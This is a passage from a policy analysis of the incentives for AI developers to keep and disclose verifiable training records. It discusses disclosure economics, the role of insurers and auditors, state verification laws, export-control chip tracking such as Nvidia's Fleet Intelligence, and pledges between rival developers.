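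Developers may also fear that if they show they can comply, governments will require them to. This has happened, for example with Finland's rule on nuclear design information. But a requirement that covers the whole industry may help an early adopter, which has already paid for its system while its rivals still have to build one. The fear is most reasonable when the rule would bind only domestic companies, or when a pilot project shows that a feature is possible but very expensive. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing a pilot's costs and failures along with its successes.

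### When silence looks like bad news

If buyers care how a model was trained, a developer may also lose money by saying nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why in separate papers in 1981. Suppose sellers know the quality of their products and can prove it, but buyers can't see it. Sellers with good products have a reason to prove their quality. Buyers therefore think less of those who stay silent, which gives the best of the remaining sellers a reason to prove theirs too. If proof costs nothing, this continues until only the worst seller is silent, and buyers can infer that its product is the worst.

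Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have models worth 90, 60 and 30 to buyers. Buyers know the three values but not which developer has which, so they pay each developer that hasn't disclosed its value the average for that group. If nobody discloses, each receives 60.

Suppose disclosure costs 20. A can prove its value, receive 90 and keep 70, which is more than the 60 it would get if no one disclosed. Buyers now know that the silent developers are worth 60 and 30, so they pay each of them 45. B would keep only 40 if it disclosed, and C only 10, so both stay silent.

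If the cost falls to 10, A keeps 80. B can now keep 50 by disclosing, more than the 45 it would get by staying silent. That leaves C as the only silent developer, and buyers pay it 30.

| Cost of disclosure | Who discloses | A keeps | B keeps | C keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | Nobody | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | A | 70 | 45 | 45 |
| 10 | A and B | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 0 | A and B; C gains nothing by it | 90 | 60 | 30 |

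B discloses only if the cost is below 15. Making checks cheaper, for example with a standard log format that every auditor accepts, could therefore lead a middling developer to disclose when it otherwise would not. But B ends up worse off than if nobody had disclosed, so a developer in its position has a reason to oppose such standards at first.

Disclosure creates no value in this example. Buyers pay 180 in total in every row, and the three developers together spend 20 on proof whether each proof costs 10 or 20. Society gains only if the information changes something, for instance if C improves its model because it can no longer pass for average.

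The argument also depends on buyers caring about what the developer proves. If only a third of them do, A's gain from disclosure falls from 30 to 10, which is less than the cost of 20, so A would stay silent too. Many customers choose a model for its price and performance and may never ask how much compute its training took.

Even attentive buyers may ignore harm to other people. A highly capable model trained in breach of a safety rule could be worth 90 to its customers, and proof of that value would not measure the danger to everyone else. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a similar problem with AI agents whose work nobody has checked. They expect verification to become a competitive advantage, but they also expect companies to profit from deploying unverified agents while others bear the risk. Their conclusions come from an economic model of people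 checking AI output, so they are only indirect evidence about training. They suggest that market pressure will be weakest where the damage falls on people who aren't customers.

A developer may also stay silent for innocent reasons, such as lost records, a trade secret or its lawyers' advice. Suppose buyers know that A kept no records and can't prove anything. The three silent developers are then worth 60 on average, so B gains nothing by disclosing, even if disclosure is free. The situation today is roughly the same, because so few frontier developers offer strong evidence about their training that buyers can't conclude much from one company's silence.

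The report on the OpenAI incident opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the researchers' conclusions. Auditors of training runs could include a similar statement about what a developer withheld, so that readers would not have to guess whether it mattered to the findings.

### Which features pay for themselves

| Feature | What the developer gains | What others gain | Does it pay for itself? |
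|---|---|---|---|
| Compute logs | Less wasted chip time, faster fault-finding | A compute count they can check | Yes |
| Provenance: code, data, parent models and hashes | A list of affected models, evidence in disputes | Evidence of a model's origins | Yes, for most developers |
| Attestation | Better protection of weights | Proof that chips are genuine | Usually, on chips that support it |
| Determinism on one type of hardware | Faster debugging | Exact re-runs | Probably at 2 per cent overhead, doubtful at 8 |
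| Re-execution by an outsider | Little beyond its own debugging | Evidence that the record is true | No |
| Proof that no hidden run took place | Very little | Most of the benefit | No |

The case for early adoption is strongest for logs. The unexplained chip time in the worked ledger would have cost about $24 million, and any finance department would want that spending explained. Provenance records are nearly as easy to justify because developers already need most of them to restart failed runs and manage later versions. Sending a daily hash to an outside party adds almost no expense and makes the record far more useful in a dispute.

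Re-execution is different because the developer and the auditor want to repeat different steps. An engineer repeats a step where the loss suddenly jumped, while an auditor picks steps at random. In an honest run, nearly all of the auditor's steps will match the record, so the developer learns little from the repeats it pays for.

A developer gains even less from proof that it carried out no hidden run, because it already knows whether it did. To prove this to others, it would have to account for all its chips, including those that serve customers or run secret research. The benefit would go to its rivals and the public. Shavit argues that verifiable rules would let competitors spend more on safety without fearing that others were secretly cutting corners. Each developer would benefit from its rivals' proof but bear the burden of producing its own, so all of them may wait unless a customer,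 insurer or government gives them a reason to go first.

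## What customers, insurers, suppliers and governments can offer

A developer with good logs needs little incentive to lodge a daily hash of them with an outsider, but much more to pay for re-runs or account for every chip it owns. Customers, insurers, suppliers and governments can provide that incentive even where no law requires verification, because they control things developers want, such as contracts, insurance, chips, electricity and export licences. So far, they seem to have used this leverage mainly to learn where chips are and how finished models behave, and very little to learn how developers train those models.

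### Buyers

The US government already attaches conditions of this kind to cloud services. Under FedRAMP, which began in 2011, a cloud company must pass a security assessment before handling federal agencies' data. An accredited private firm usually carries out the assessment, the cloud company pays for it, and other agencies can reuse the result. Shavit points to FedRAMP as a precedent for training checks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

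The developer would pay for the evidence first and recover the cost through its prices. In 2025, the US Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers. The package of logs and sampled checkpoints would cost about $910,000, less than half a per cent of a $200 million contract. An AAL-3 audit costs several million dollars a year, which would be a few per cent of the contract.

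A private customer can ask for the same evidence in an ordinary contract. The model on sale has usually finished training, so the customer can ask only for records that already exist. The terms for the next model therefore matter more. They could require the developer to deposit hashes with a named third party from the first training step, keep its checkpoints until an audit is complete, let an auditor re-run about 30 randomly chosen segments of the training, and refund part of the price if it can't produce this evidence.

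Such terms reward a developer for keeping a good record of one model. They do little to encourage compute accounting, because a hospital that buys a model has no reason to pay for proof about the developer's other chips.

FedRAMP, the US government's security review for cloud services, works because agencies are supposed to reject providers that haven't passed it. Agencies already buy AI models without training records, and refusing to do so might mean giving up the best model available. A threat to refuse is more credible if several developers can meet the requirement, which is a good reason to require logs and hashes first and exact re-runs later.

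### Insurers

Insurers pay when a model causes losses they cover, so they have their own reasons to ask how it was made. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers can charge less to developers that submit to outside verification. Suppose a developer buys $500 million of cover at a premium of 3 per cent, or $15 million a year. A discount of about 6 per cent would pay for the basic package of records.

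The insurer would offer this discount only if it expected the records to reduce claims by at least as much. Most claims will probably concern what a model did to its users, and an insurer learns more about those from safety tests than from a FLOP count. The list of parent models may be more valuable. If hundreds of insured companies build products on the same defective model, they may all claim at once. An insurer that knows which models share a parent can limit how much of that risk it takes on.

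Insurance also penalizes lying, because an insurer can generally refuse a claim or cancel the policy if the customer misstated something important when applying. A developer that invented its training record might therefore pay for insurance and still not be covered.

The insurance market for AI risks is still unsettled. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude these risks. They also want government buyers to insist that frontier developers have explicit cover for AI-related harm. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from this, but the reasoning seems sound. Nobody has much reason to ask a developer detailed questions while ordinary policies leave it unclear whether AI is covered. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers can't price the risk until the law makes clear who is liable for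 what.

Developers can also avoid insurers' questions by choosing an undemanding insurer, buying less cover, or bearing their own losses, which is easiest for the largest companies. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million loses the same amount in a $500 million accident as in a $50 billion one, so it has little financial reason to demand evidence about the very worst outcomes.

### Legal credit for voluntary checks

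Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are private bodies that a government approves to check AI systems. A developer volunteers for the check, usually pays for it, and in return has a better defence if somebody sues.

California adopted a cautious version in September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an organisation can become an IVO. Applicants must show that they are competent and describe the methods they would use. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending IVOs, taking into account conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. Nobody has to hire an IVO, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary.

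The law offers a modest reward for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version of the law would have shielded developers from tort claims if they met standards set by a private organisation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

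SB 813 doesn't mention training compute or training records, and it tells the agency to judge IVOs by criteria that concern an AI system or model "in operation". But applicants propose their own methods, so an applicant could include hash checks and re-runs. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and these groups could be a good place to agree on a log format.

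California's second law regulates AI auditors. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors can sell or conduct audits covered by the law. Auditors pay an annual fee and give each client a signed, dated statement that the audit followed the law. People can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

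An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way. An auditor can therefore give a client a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends, unless another independence rule prevents it. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for moves in both directions between auditor and client. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that the register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year under the July 2025 version of the bill.

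Connecticut acted before California. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Connecticut's law, enacted in spring 2026, creates a multi-year pilot in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). An Ohio bill would give verified developers a stronger advantage than either state's measure. Hadfield and Freedman explain that a court would presume a verified developer had taken reasonable care, and the person suing would have to show otherwise.

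| State | What the developer gains in court | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | The court can consider the audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case | Law; criteria for IVOs due by 1 January 2028 |
| Connecticut | Certification helps, without full protection | Law; pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Ohio | A presumption of reasonable care, which the other side can rebut | Bill |

A developer could exploit any of these by commissioning a narrow audit and presenting it to a jury as if it covered everything. An audit of how a chatbot handles questions about self-harm would be no evidence that its training record is complete. Each certificate should therefore name the claims the IVO checked and the assurance level it reached.

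### Who chooses and pays the checker

The Institute for Law & AI objects that under most of these plans the developer chooses and pays its IVO, so a strict IVO may lose clients to a lenient one. The institute would instead make liability insurance compulsory, so that the organisation judging the risk loses its own money if it judges badly. The law would still not require developers to keep any particular record.

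Supporters of IVOs have several replies. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that the company that builds a system, the organisation that tests it and the government that sets the standard are separate. Hadfield and Fathom's head, Freedman, note that the IVO designs and runs the tests, and that the government can revoke its licence. SB 813 lets IVOs charge the companies they assess market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result.

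Even if payment by result is banned, the conflict of interest remains, because the developer can hire someone else next year. The threat of revoking an IVO's licence is enough only if the government is sufficiently likely to notice a bad audit. Suppose an IVO has ten clients, each worth $5 million over the next five years. Failing one of them may cost it $5 million, while passing that client dishonestly risks its licence and the full $50 million. The IVO then gains financially from dishonesty if the chance of losing its licence is below 10 per cent.

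Good training records would raise that chance. Two experts may honestly disagree about whether a model is safe enough, so a lenient verdict is hard to expose. But if an IVO reports that 30 segments matched, a second auditor can repeat those 30 and check the result. The IVO could still help its client by accepting a loose tolerance or leaving some chips out of the accounts, so the standard has to set the sample size, tolerance and scope beforehand.

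Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accounting firms of US public companies. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund that assigns auditors at random. Insurers would only partly solve the problem because they also compete for customers, but they are probably better placed than an IVO to say no to a client.

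### Faster permits for data centres

Governments also control how quickly a developer can build. In a series on American AI infrastructure, the Institute for Progress proposes "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The federal government would speed up permits and help finance power plants there, and companies would commit to stronger security in return. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and the institute argues that easier access to energy is the most valuable thing the government can offer these companies.

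The institute's figures give a rough idea of how much a company might pay to open a data centre sooner. It puts the capital cost of an H100 data centre at about $45,000 per GPU, or $11,250 a year over four years. For 100,000 GPUs, that comes to about $94 million a month. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, Cankaya's targets of 1 to 10 per cent would allow $30 million to $300 million for taps and audit computers. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, opening ten days to just over three months sooner would cover that cost.

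The proposal concerns theft of models by foreign hackers, but to support verification of training, the same agreement could also require a room for taps, chips that support attestation, and an approved route for sending hashes out of the building, which strict security rules might otherwise obstruct, as they did at Olkiluoto 3. A permit office can check all of these on the plans or on site, but it can't check in advance whether the developer will keep honest records for the next five years. It also loses most of its leverage once the site has power, so a developer could promise a great deal to get connected and then do the minimum. The government could keep some leverage by releasing the power in stages, each after a satisfactory audit.

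### Export licences and remote access

Chip exporters want export licences, and the US government wants to know where the chips go. If chips could reliably report their identity and location, the government could grant licences more readily. The chipmaker would pay to develop this feature, and the cloud company running the chips would have to install and maintain it.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed mandatory location checks for advanced chips sold abroad. Nvidia has resisted built-in trackers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company as saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

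Another bill deals with foreign companies that rent American chips instead of buying them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes renting as now one of the easiest ways around the export rules. The Remote Access Security Act would clarify that export controls cover some of this use, and cloud companies would have to check more carefully who their customers are. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but Tom's Hardware reports that it has stalled in the Senate.

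The Department of Commerce then acted without Congress, introducing remote-access rules that TecnoAndroid dates to 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that serves customers in countries that can't buy them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand as a result.

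These rules give cloud companies a strong reason to record who rented which chips and for how long. A verifier could use the same records to find training that a developer did on rented chips abroad. Location reports help less because, as TecnoAndroid points out, they do not show who is using a chip. A company could rent through an intermediary, for example.

Physical checks can also fail. US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). According to the indictment, an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks. Attestation would catch replicas because they have no secret key to sign with.

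### How Fleet Intelligence became a requirement

Nvidia's monitoring software is the best recent example of a verification feature that spread because a supplier insisted on it. Nvidia at first openly opposed anything that looked like remote control. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible tracking and shut-off features in the H20, a chip the company sold in China (Export Compliance Daily, *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips*, 2025). Days later, Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025).

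That December, Nvidia presented its monitoring software as an optional tool for finding overheated or idle chips. The software could also estimate a chip's location, but Jacobs thought it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because an operator with something to hide could decline to use it. Exame reports that the software became generally available in May 2026 and is free.

On 6 November, Bloomberg reported the first requirement to join Fleet Intelligence, which applied to cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, which are in short supply, according to Tom's Hardware. Other companies could still decline to join, and Nvidia had not made clear whether existing partners would have to.

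On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It described the software as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Department of Commerce agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and to apply the new remote-access rules worldwide.

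| Date | Who had to use it | What they risked by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nobody | Nothing |
| May 2026 | Nobody; generally available and free | The dashboard |
| Early November 2026 | New cloud partners in Southeast Asia | Partner status and preferred access to chips |
| 30 November 2026 | Neoclouds outside the United States | Not stated |

The announcement gave no starting date. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to a company that refuses, but Nvidia would then lose revenue.

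Political pressure explains much of the timing of Nvidia's announcement. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* links it to growing scrutiny of whether the company had done enough to keep its best chips out of China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from three House committees the day after the announcement and to appear before a Senate committee on 3 December, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Tom's Hardware reports that S&P Global Ratings had also warned of a possible downgrade, partly because of stricter export controls and allegations about diverted chips.

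Fleet Intelligence went from optional to required in less than a year, much faster than any of the proposed chip features could reach the market. It helped that the software already existed, was free and was of some use to customers. A requirement to install new hardware or accept slower training would have met much more resistance. The figure of more than 100,000 GPUs is of little use for judging the requirement's effect, because Nvidia gave the figure in the same statement that announced the requirement.

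### Certificate Transparency, and whether a condition is voluntary

Web security is an older example with a clearer result. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a file in which a company known as a certificate authority confirms that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves false certificates for Google and other sites. Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, whose specification appeared in 2013.

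Certificate Transparency uses the same tools as a training record. The certificate authority sends each new certificate to a public append-only log built as a Merkle tree, and the log returns a signed timestamp. Site owners can search the logs for certificates issued for their sites that they didn't request. Google's Chrome browser required these timestamps for one premium type of certificate from 2015, and for all new certificates issued after April 2018. Apple introduced a similar rule later that year. No law required this, but a certificate authority would soon have lost its customers if its certificates set off warnings in the main browsers.

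Training records have no equivalent of the browser yet. The closest candidates are the cloud platforms and websites that distribute models. They could refuse to list a model unless its developer had submitted a chain of hashes. An automatic check for this would take a few seconds. But several of the largest cloud companies train frontier models or have invested in companies that do, so they might not want to impose such a rule. Developers that sell access only through their own websites could ignore it.

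A public log also does less to expose false training records than false certificates. The bank knows which certificates it requested, so it recognises a false one as soon as it appears in the log. Auditors would still have to re-run samples, because nobody outside the developer knows what a training record should contain.

Whether adoption under a supplier's condition is voluntary depends on whose choice is meant. Nvidia announced the requirement in its own name, but under pressure from Congress, and eTeknix sees it as a way to apply the government's new rules. A neocloud can refuse only if it can do without Nvidia's chips, and few could. A developer that rents from that neocloud may not be consulted. For developers, the condition therefore works much like a regulation, except that Nvidia can change it without a vote and they can't appeal to a court in the usual way.

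A supplier's condition is also a poor way to spread features that the supplier doesn't need. Nvidia wants to keep its right to export, so it asks for identity and location, which its government cares about. It has no comparable reason to ask what data its customers train on, and asking could drive them to its competitors. Such a condition could plausibly spread attestation and basic compute logs, but probably not training records or re-runs.

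### Promises between rivals

Rival developers can promise to prove what they have trained if the other does too, which no supplier can offer. Suppose each would spend 20 units on its own proof and gain 30 from the other's, because it could stop worrying about a secret training run. If both provide proof, each is better off by 10. But a developer that receives the other's proof without providing its own gains the full 30. The Institute for Progress describes the same problem with security, where a company that spends enough to keep out state-backed hackers risks falling behind.

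If each developer promises to provide proof only when the other does, neither can get the 30 without providing proof itself, and both prefer 10 to nothing. For this to work, each must be able to tell whether the other has kept its promise. "We will lodge a daily hash of our training record with this auditor from the first of the month in which two of these three companies do so" is easy to check. "We will be transparent if others are" fails because everyone can claim that the others haven't done enough.

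The best-known promises of 2026 are less specific. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for embedded outside evaluators, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes.

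None of the measures in those accounts commits a developer to keeping a training record. An embedded evaluator or external auditor could ask to see one, but would find only what the developer had chosen to save. It would take little effort to add a short list of records to the pledges: settings, seeds, data order, parent models and a hash lodged every day. Two cautious rivals could start by exchanging only hashes, and later agree on a shared auditor to re-run a few training segments at each company.

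Companies can also use promises to keep regulators away. Hadfield and Freedman warn that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules and make companies look accountable when they are not. A pledge with a named auditor, a start date and a list of records is harder to use this way, because outsiders can see when a company breaks it.

### Preparing for rules that may come

Developers can respond to the prospect of a legal duty before it exists. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Illinois is due to begin requiring audits in 2028. California's criteria for IVOs are due the same year, and its register of auditors is due in 2029.

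A model that a developer trains in 2027 may still be on sale when these dates arrive, and its training record can't be created afterwards. If the developer would have to repeat a $100 million run or withdraw the model without a record, spending $910,000 on records now makes sense as long as it sees more than about a 1 per cent chance of facing that choice. This calculation overstates the case somewhat, because lawmakers often exempt existing products, and a regulator would be unlikely to ban every model on the market for lacking records that developers did not have to keep.

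The expected rules also give developers more reason to adopt some features than others. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, as the Institute for Law & AI describes it, concern risk assessments, internal controls and outside auditors, so a developer preparing for them would start with logs and documents. It would have little reason to pay for determinism, network taps or full compute accounting until a draft rule mentioned them. Waiting is riskier for buildings and chips than for software, because a data centre that opens in 2027 will probably still be running when the rules take effect.
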